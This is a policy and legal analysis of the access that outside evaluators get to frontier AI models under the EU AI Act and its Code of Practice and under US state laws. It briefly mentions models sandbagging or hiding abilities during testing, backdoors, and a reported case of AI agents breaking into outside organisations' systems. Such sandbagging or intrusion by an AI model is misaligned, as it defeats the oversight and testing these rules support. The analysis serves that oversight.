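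One recital also recognises that appropriate measures will "often" require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A recital only guides interpretation, and "often" allows exceptions. But Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 apply the same standard to evaluations and elicitation without the word "often". Since access must be adequate for those evaluations, a company can't justify access that is too limited for a state-of-the-art test by showing that its competitors offer no more.

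The AI Act also supports this reading. Article 55(1)(a), which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Under the chapter's own terms, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a lenient reading of the Code may not protect a company. It remains uncertain where the state of the art lies, because the glossary defines it only as somewhere beyond best practice.

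### Three proposed levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an answer based on expert consultation and a survey of public evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models. Their taxonomy separates access to the model from information about it and the time available for testing. Information, for example, can range from a company's unsupported claims about its internal tests to full reports and transcripts.

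More access, time or documentation can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with little time can use log-probabilities to get a firm result from fewer samples. But good documentation does not replace deep access when the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

The paper combines these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches each to one of the standards in the definition of "appropriate".

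| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chains of thought, classifiers switched on or off | AL1 plus unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, classifier responses | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
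| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, assertions about internal tests | AL1 plus tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, where release depends on the results |

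If this mapping is right, a company must give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version, and must also let them fine-tune on their own data whenever the Code requires the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because companies have already offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom datasets, and existing safeguards can address most of the security risk. They consider white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator has piloted it on a closed model.

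The words "whether through" in the definition suggest that the three standards are alternative routes to the same end, whereas the mapping treats them as ascending levels. On that reading, the only test is whether the access is suitable and necessary. Best practice would not be enough if the evaluation needed more, and a company wouldn't have to give innovative access to an evaluator who didn't need it. Charnock and colleagues partly concede this, noting that neither best practice nor the state of the art is necessarily sufficient to comply.

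The label "best practice" also fits AL1 poorly. Charnock and colleagues cite company documents that support black-box access before release, but they add helpful-only versions by inference from Measure 3.5, reasoning that the security risks and costs should be similar before and after release. That is a sensible argument about what the Code requires, but not evidence of what companies accept. The paper also lacks such evidence for the 20 business days, since it reports that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

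The levels also don't match the list in Appendix 3.4 well. Full access to activations, gradients and logits, which the Code names, comes only at AL3, the experimental level, while fine-tuning, which it omits, comes at AL2. An evaluator could object that the drafters are unlikely to have included something beyond the state of the art in a minimum. A company could equally object that past offers of fine-tuning don't make it part of an access clause that omits it.

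Charnock and colleagues also judge the state of the art mostly by the access companies have already given outsiders, whereas the glossary definition also includes the forefront of research. They note that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models. If results on open models count, white-box access may already be state of the art. They acknowledge that they relied on public information and that the Code leaves room for disagreement about which level of access is appropriate when. Their paper provides useful terms for negotiating access, but a company could reasonably reject its legal conclusions.

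### The case for and against flexible wording

A fixed list of access rights can go out of date. Chains of thought, for example, are valuable while people can read them, but if later models reason in a form that people can't follow, evaluators may need activations instead. The drafters made a similar point about safety mitigations in their notes to the second draft, where they preferred to specify outcomes because a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive.

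Industry objected to fixed numbers for much the same reason. The second draft proposed that, for the highest risks, companies aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest internal non-safety project. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, replied that such targets would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The paper is right about the hours, which measure effort rather than results. Its objection that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators goes far beyond current norms is less convincing, because companies largely set those norms themselves and the Code is partly meant to change them.

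Risks also differ between models and between evaluators. A small update to a model that is weak in biology needs less scrutiny than a large jump in capability, and one of the recitals requires scrutiny to be proportionate. A company may reasonably trust one laboratory but not another with a helpful-only model. A detailed right to fine-tuning would also be easier to attack on legal grounds as going further than the AI Act, because the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that "does not impose obligations" and doesn't extend those in the Act.

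The main argument against flexible wording is that the company, which has an interest in giving less access, makes the first decision about what is appropriate. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its safety framework requirements into working risk management systems. This criticism applies more strongly to access, because the chapter describes the contents of a safety framework in some detail but defines the required access largely through a few adjectives, such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

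CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets companies choose how much risk is acceptable but makes them define their criteria in advance, so that they can't loosen them just before a release. The access clause has no such protection, so a company can decide what access is appropriate after its own tests have shown how capable the model is. CSET also criticises how little companies have to publish. This makes the circularity worse, because an evaluator turned down by one company may never learn that another agreed to the same request.

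For the time evaluators get, Appendix 3.4 already gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company that allows less has to explain why its case is unusual. The drafters could have written a similar default for access to a helpful-only version, since evaluators' need for that version is easy to predict. Flexible wording is easier to defend for activations and gradients, because the need for them depends on methods that researchers are still developing.

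### One request, followed through the clause

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is much stronger in biology than its predecessor. The old model solved 35 of 100 laboratory problems on a test, and the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80. The company has a helpful-only checkpoint of the new model and has engaged an outside evaluator for the full risk assessment. The evaluator asks for the checkpoint and for permission to fine-tune it on worked laboratory problems.

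The request for the checkpoint is easy to justify. The public version refuses most of the problems, so access to it alone is not adequate for measuring skill. The checkpoint is suitable, and it is necessary unless the company can show that another method, such as jailbreaking the public version, brings out the same ability. The company can't rely on the words "if it exists" because the checkpoint does exist.

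A complete refusal would be very hard to defend. The company might object that the checkpoint dates from before the last stage of training and differs from the model it will release, but it can address this by explaining the differences and letting the evaluator test both versions. It also can't rely on what its competitors do, because after such a jump in ability it can't conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. To keep the checkpoint secure, the company can hold it on its own servers, limit access to a few named people and record their queries.

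Whether fine-tuning is required is less certain and may depend on how the checkpoint performs. If it solves 90 problems, it is already over the threshold and the company has to add the stronger safeguards, so the company can argue that fine-tuning is unnecessary for that decision. If the checkpoint solves 72, fine-tuning could determine whether the stronger safeguards are needed, because a modest improvement would take it past 80.

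At 72, the evaluator can argue that access without fine-tuning isn't adequate for state-of-the-art elicitation, and that the list in Appendix 3.4 is only a minimum. Charnock and colleagues' AL2, which they think might suit significant jumps in capability, supports the request. The company can answer that the clause doesn't mention fine-tuning and offer to do the training itself. That may be enough if the company uses the evaluator's examples and lets the evaluator check that training ran long enough, but not if it chooses easier examples and reports only a final score.

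Because training on biology problems could make the model more dangerous, the company could reasonably insist on running the training on its own servers, screening the evaluator's staff and deleting the fine-tuned version afterwards. Filtering out the difficult biology examples would be harder to justify, since the test depends on them. If the company still refuses to allow fine-tuning, it should record why the evaluation could do without it, which would be difficult to explain with a score of 72 against a threshold of 80.

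## When the EU duty reaches outside evaluators and who enforces it

The company in this example had already engaged an outside evaluator, and Appendix 3.5 of the chapter determines whether it had to. In a full risk assessment, a Signatory must run its own tests and "will ensure" that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" also test the model. It must give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", and Appendix 3.5 refers to Appendix 3.4 for what each of these means.

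An outside evaluator therefore has the same claim to a helpful-only version as the company's own team. If the company's biologists test that version while outsiders get the public one, the company has to explain why the outsiders need less access for the same evaluation. The duty also applies separately to each systemic risk, so a laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of biology can't also serve as the evaluator for cyberattacks unless it has expertise in them.

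However, the provision does not entitle any particular evaluator to be appointed. The company chooses its evaluators, and an organisation that offers to test a model and gets no reply has no claim to access under Appendix 3.5.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

Under Appendix 3.5, an outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models, have suitable information security protocols, and agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see. For evaluation teams in general, Appendix 3.4 suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

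These conditions concern competence and trustworthiness, not independence. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on both qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, says evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office describes these as its current views, which may change.

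Financial independence will be the hardest of these to score, because the company chooses the evaluator and may also pay it. The field is small, so a strict standard could exclude much of it. A loose standard would admit evaluators who depend on the same few companies for their next contract.

Signatories also promise not to undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of test runs "without express permission from the evaluators". A company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, and later scores would then partly measure memorisation. Under this promise, a company needs the evaluator's consent to record queries, which is one of the security precautions that Charnock and colleagues suggest. It may also need consent to run the blocking classifiers that Anthropic now requires in external evaluations, since classifiers analyse inputs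 or outputs.

Under the wording, storage without the evaluator's permission counts as undermining the evaluation, so a company would struggle to defend even a sealed log that staff open only if they suspect misuse. The simplest solution is a contract in which the evaluator permits a limited log.

The access is also "without prejudice to" Appendix 4.4, point (1), which calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might get read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage such access. The checks are meant to guard against people who seek work with a company in order to steal or tamper with its models. The clause keeps these checks in place but doesn't reduce what an evaluator may receive after passing them. It matters most for evaluators who work inside the company with staff accounts, since they may count as contractors. A company that starts the checks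 late shouldn't deduct the delay from the testing time.

### The exit for models no riskier than an earlier one

A Signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, the reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and been covered by a Model Report to the AI Office. The Signatory must also know the reference model well. The chapter assumes this for the Signatory's own models, but for another company's model the Signatory needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

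Appendix 2.2 then sets three tests for the new model, which the company applies to each risk separately:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- On lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the two, for example in capabilities or safety mitigations, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

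The company may disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, but it must leave enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The biology model in the earlier example, which went from solving 35 out of 100 problems to solving 72, clearly fails. An update that solves 36 might pass for biology but still need an outside evaluator for cyberattacks if it had become much better at hacking.

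This exemption is reasonable for minor updates, but it has two weaknesses. The company runs the benchmarks itself, so a model that hides its abilities during testing could escape an outside evaluation that might have revealed them. Also, a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation.

It is also unclear whether a company can use the exit repeatedly. If it released five updates, each scoring one point higher than the last, and compared each only with its predecessor, the score could rise from 35 to 40 without any outside test. A passage in Appendix 2 counts against allowing this. If a reference model loses its status and the company finds no replacement, the company must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the newer model's full assessment. This implies that a model that used the exit hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't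 be the next reference. The company might reply that an assessment is complete once the company has done everything that applied at the time, but that reading would let small increases add up unchecked.

A company that relies on the exemption must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require it to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

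### The exit for a failed search

The other exception applies if a Signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The chapter's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is also appropriate for most evaluations. A company should therefore open the call at least eight weeks before it needs the results, and a call that opens a month before release is hard to describe as early.

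During drafting, the think tank interface proposed making outside assessment the default, with exemptions only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text also includes a four-week search, but only as an example, and adds the exemption for similarly safe models. It also refers to failing to "appoint" an evaluator, whereas interface's proposal referred to failing to find one.

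That difference could matter for access. Suppose a qualified evaluator answers the call but declines the job because the company offers only the public model. The company has failed to appoint anyone and could try to claim the exemption. The better reading is that it doesn't qualify, because Appendix 3.5 requires adequate access and the search failed only because the company didn't offer it. The case would be harder to judge if the company turned away a qualified evaluator over price or confidentiality terms.

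After a failed search, the company's own evaluations must still meet the whole of Appendix 3. When the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must take into account the extra uncertainty from the missing outside tests. For example, if its own team measured 72 and the threshold for stronger safeguards was 80, it might have to add those safeguards anyway because nobody outside has checked the result. The chapter doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add, so a company could make only a token adjustment. Even if the search before release fails, the company still has a separate duty under Measure 3.5 to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

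### Whether the Code goes further than the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't expressly require any of this outside testing. Article 55(1) sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A company can read the duty to evaluate as one its own staff can perform.

The AI Office takes a broader view. On its page about the July workshop, it calls the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks and refers to Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate those risks. This suggests how the Office will apply the Act, but the phrase does not necessarily mean that external evaluators are required, and the EU courts make the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

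In position papers in the German lobby register, industry objected to the drafts, arguing that the Act leaves the choice between internal and external testing to companies. It also complained that several draft commitments covered AI systems, meaning whole products, when the relevant duties concern only models.

The final chapter contains a partial reply. Samwald and colleagues cite a legal basis for each commitment. For the commitment on risk analysis, which includes the evaluations, they cite Article 55(1) and a recital of the Act. In a recital of the chapter itself, they accept that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems. They add that a risk assessment should still consider the surrounding software where reasonably foreseeable, because it affects what the model does and how well its safeguards work. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life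 Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs also describe the Code as voluntary.

The objection is right about the wording of Article 55, and the legal basis the chapter cites doesn't fully answer it. But a code that only repeated the Act would not help companies much if they want to know what "state of the art" means in practice. The Code is voluntary, which is a good answer to the objection for a company that can realistically comply in another way, but a less convincing one if the AI Office measures everyone against the Code.

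### Who has signed and what others must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to evaluator access. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Signing gives a company what CSET calls a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that it complies with the Act if it follows the Code. The presumption isn't conclusive, and failing to follow the Code isn't itself an offence. A Signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would lose the presumption, and the Commission would then have to show that the company had breached Article 55.

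A company that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by Appendix 3.5, but must show by other adequate means that it meets Article 55. It could, for example, document state-of-the-art tests by a well-resourced internal team and explain why outsiders would have added little. In practice, the AI Office may still judge the company against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". If that is the Office's view, a company that uses no outside evaluators will have to justify the omission whether or not it has signed.

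### The Commission's own right of access

The Commission can also test models itself, under a power that doesn't depend on the Code. Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92*, based on the Act as at 27 July 2026, covers evaluations to check compliance and to investigate systemic risks. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. As quoted on ai-act-law.eu, the article allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a program query a model.

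The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each decision to request access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and may include:

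- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model;
- "all levels of access granted to employees".

The company must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

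Neither the article nor the regulation mentions unmitigated versions or fine-tuning, but together they probably cover both. If employees use a helpful-only version, employee-level access includes it. If no such version exists, the Commission could call the model's refusals a technical constraint that impedes the test. The company might object that the rule concerns constraints on access, such as rate limits, not the model's trained behaviour. That is a fair reading, but it makes little difference if the Commission asks for the weights, because its experts could then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

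Access to the weights would also allow fine-tuning. Without the weights, the Commission could still request fine-tuning access on the grounds that the company's own researchers fine-tune its models. The right to modify the system state is a weaker basis for this request because it applies only "during interaction with the model", which suggests changing the model's internal activity as it runs rather than retraining it.

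A company could challenge a demand for weights in court, since Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can't extend the Act. The challenge looks fairly weak, because the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad and source code is only an example. The company would have a better case if a simple interface were enough for the Commission's planned evaluation.

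Outside evaluators benefit from this power only if the Commission appoints them as its experts. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list, from the Act's scientific panel or through public procurement. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts from at least the previous 12 months with the company under evaluation or any other provider. Work for companies under Appendix 3.5 could therefore count against evaluators who later want to work for the Commission, though the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop confirms that the criteria for evaluators under the Code are separate from those for the Commission's experts.

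| Part of the access clause | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Full risk assessment, at least before release | Insufficient information about compliance, or an investigation of systemic risks |
| Recipient | Qualified evaluator that the company appoints | AI Office, or experts that the Commission appoints |
| Object of access | Items in Appendix 3.4, including the version with the fewest mitigations | Whatever the decision specifies, possibly including weights |
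| Qualifier | "adequate", "as appropriate" | "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Exit | Similarly safe model or failed search | No comparable exit |
| Sanction | None in the Code itself | Fine |

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act or refusing access for an evaluation. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum as the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover:

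maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × turnover)

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission act on a prima facie finding of infringement and keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The delay could cost the company more than the fine.

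### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, had said before then that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" (reported by Pisonero Hernández). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. With so few staff, the office will probably need outside experts for demanding tests.

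So far the Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. She did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports requests to more than 30 companies, but according to Euractiv those requests concerned copyright, so the number of companies that had to answer questions about evaluators is not public.

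These requests are a preliminary step, but if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and failure to answer that one can lead to a fine. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely candidates for the first evaluation under Article 92. During tests in the summer, agents from both companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before sending formal requests. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the Office will have grounds for an evaluation. It doesn't appear to have started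 one by early December 2026. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

The two cases may also test whether the Act covers models still in development, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to demand access to a model before its release, when an evaluation could do the most good. A company might also argue that a helpful-only version is exempt because customers never get it. That argument is weaker once the public version is on sale, because the helpful-only version is then a means of evaluating a model that the Act clearly covers.

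The AI Office is also considering deeper access for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its questions include how to resolve disputes over an assessment's scope and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access they received and what the company refused. A right to publish refusals would help other evaluators show what companies are willing to provide.

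## State laws that require only disclosure of outside testing

California and New York regulate outside testing more lightly than the EU does. Their laws require the largest AI companies to publish how they use outside testers and how much those testers were involved with each new model. A company must report this whether it gives testers a helpful-only version or only the public product. Neither law requires companies to use outside testers or gives anyone a right of access.

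Supporters of this approach expect publicity to prompt some of the outside testing that a legal requirement would. A company may hire an outside tester to avoid having to admit that nobody outside had tested its model. The pressure to do so depends on how much detail the company must publish.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, into law on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

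The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill's near-final provisions in a September analysis. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and how well its mitigations work. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

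The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Smaller companies that train frontier models publish a more basic report that doesn't have to cover outside evaluators.

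SB 53 doesn't mention unmitigated versions or evaluators' access to models. It mentions fine-tuning only to count the computing power used to develop a model. A company that gave outside evaluators only the public product would therefore comply, as long as it reported their involvement truthfully and hadn't promised more in its framework. So would a company that used no outside evaluators and said so. Like the invented access clause at the start, SB 53 has a trigger and a sanction, but unlike that clause, it doesn't specify who must get access or what they must get access to.

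The word "approaches" also gives a company wide discretion. A company could describe its approach to using third parties as "We consult external experts where we think it useful," which would commit it to almost nothing.

### What SB 53 lost before it passed

Earlier versions of the bill required much more detail. The July 8, 2025 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, required companies to disclose "the time and extent of predeployment access" they gave outside assessors. Companies also had to disclose whether the assessors were independent and what constraints the company had placed on the assessment or on what the assessors could tell the public and government officials.

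That version also gave outsiders no right of access, but a company that offered them only the public product would have had trouble describing the "extent" of their access without revealing this. Under the final wording, the company can report that an outside laboratory spent three weeks testing for biological risks without saying which version of the model the laboratory used.

On July 16, the committee added a requirement to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030. It relied on a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also included an audit. The group had argued that transparency isn't enough by itself, because companies can disclose only what they know. The committee compared a company that assesses itself to students who grade their own exams. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over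 Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill 9 to 0, despite renewed objections from the industry.

The audit clause required a company to show the auditor everything it had written to meet the law's requirements, along with "any other materials reasonably necessary to perform the assessment". The assessment covered whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

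The clause would have given a compliance auditor access to "materials", which most naturally means documents, test results and other records. An auditor could have argued for access to the model in some cases. If the company had promised in its protocol that a helpful-only version would stay below a certain score on a hacking test, and the records of the test were incomplete, rerunning it might have been the only way to check. But the company could have answered that the auditor should report the gap in the records instead. The clause would hardly ever have given an outsider a helpful-only model, and it would not have supported a request for fine-tuning.

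Its main value would have been to let an auditor reading the files find that a company had promised outside tests of an unmitigated version and then skipped them.

The September 5 version of the bill no longer included the audit. According to the committee's September analysis, the audit was one of several provisions dropped or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill.

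These groups' July objections were to the version without the audit, so they don't show what the groups disliked about it. They complained about vague definitions, the cost of paperwork and the danger that detailed disclosures would help attackers. The best-documented objection to audits, made in comments on the expert group's draft report, was that the evaluation industry was immature, standards were lacking and evaluators had difficulty getting access to models. The committee had tried to meet this objection by delaying the audit until 2030, but its clause did little about access to models, so that difficulty might well have remained.

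The July letters help explain the weaker disclosure rule. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked that companies provide "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any part third parties had played. The final law is very close to this request, though the letter may not have caused the change.

| Point | Version of July 8, 2025 | Committee amendments of July 16 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
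| Report on outside testers | Time and extent of access, independence, constraints | Same | Extent of their involvement |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Duty concerning the company's own framework | Write, implement and publish it | Same | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| False statements about following the framework | No specific ban | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements in good faith |
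| Protection for outside testers who report to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The final text is stronger in one respect, because it expressly requires a company to "comply with" its framework. The July versions required a company only to "write, implement" and publish one. Under that wording, a company could have argued that it had implemented a protocol by setting up the necessary teams and procedures, even if it sometimes departed from the protocol. The final wording makes that argument much harder.

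### New York's RAISE Act

New York reached almost the same result, but only after amending its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Lawmakers then passed the changes she had negotiated with them as a separate amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

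New York's amended RAISE Act matches California's SB 53 on outside testing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Large developers in New York will therefore also have to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not give those evaluators a right to access an unmitigated version or to fine-tune the model. A company that offered them only the public product would comply in New York on the same conditions as in California.

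The text that Hochul signed in December relied on a "safety and security protocol" and had no equivalent of California's transparency report, so it didn't make companies report on outside evaluators for each release. Instead, it set more demands for the company's own conduct. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised RAISE for requiring safety protocols to be reasonable, a standard that SB 53 lacks.

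The signed text also required the protocol to describe how the company tests whether its model could be misused or modified in ways that increase the risk of critical harm. This is the closest either state came to requiring tests with fine-tuning. Training a model on harmful examples is an obvious way to modify it, and a company could hardly describe a credible test of that risk without trying it. But the company could do the training itself, without involving outsiders. The amended law replaced the protocol with California's framework, which has no such requirement.

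RAISE also originally required a yearly outside audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the audit would check compliance with the law's safety and security requirements, after which the company would publish a redacted report. Like the Californian clause, the requirement was meant for compliance auditors, who need unredacted records much more often than access to a helpful-only model.

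Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed. The JD Supra article, written before the amendment, says that the text signed in December still included it. In July 2025, the California committee also listed it as part of the bill that New York had passed, but the committee's footnote linked to print A, and Hochul signed print B. The committee may have been describing an earlier draft. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms only that earlier drafts had the requirement and the final law doesn't.

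The reasons New York dropped its audit requirement are also less clear than California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. That explains the general direction of the amendments but not who objected to the audit in particular. Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, and California had already dropped its own audit.

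### Massachusetts S. 2630

A Massachusetts legislative committee reported the state Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025) on October 16, 2025, less than three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 53, the bill appears to require disclosure without giving evaluators a right of access, so a company that gave outsiders only the public product could comply. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), the bill then went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee. It was still there in March 2026.

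On July 24, 2026, the Senate passed an economic development package that includes AI rules, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports. Barry Finegold, whose petition led to S. 2630, also sponsored these rules, which go further by requiring independent evaluation. The House version has no rules on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that negotiators from both chambers have had the package since July 30. If they don't agree by January 5, 2027, the package lapses with the session's other unfinished bills, which would include S. 2630.

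### Holding a company to its own promises

A disclosure law can still lead to access indirectly. Suppose a company writes in its framework that an independent laboratory will test a helpful-only version for biological risks before every major release, but then releases a model after giving the laboratory only the public product. California's SB 53 doesn't mention helpful-only versions, but the attorney general can sue the company for a penalty of up to $1 million because it failed to comply with its own framework.

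This works only if the promise is specific. If the framework says the company "may" involve outside experts, or will give them "appropriate" access, the attorney general has little to enforce. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU Code's glossary, which defines "appropriate" more strictly than usual. The law may encourage vagueness, since companies can avoid some penalties by keeping their promises general. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could say it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That is a fair criticism of the law's wording, although few companies would want to publish such a statement.

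The EU Code could make some of the promises companies make under state law more specific. Signatories must already give outside evaluators adequate access, and at least one, Anthropic, covers the Code and California's SB 53 in the same document. If a company describes the access it gives evaluators in the part that serves as its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general could enforce a commitment the company made because of the Code. A careful company would avoid this by keeping its European commitments in a separate section.

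A company can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. This is mostly right, but the timing matters. A company that releases the model before changing the framework has already broken the promise, while one that changes the framework first can release the model before publishing the new version. Leaving the old promise online during those weeks might be a misleading statement, but a company that published the change immediately would risk little besides criticism.

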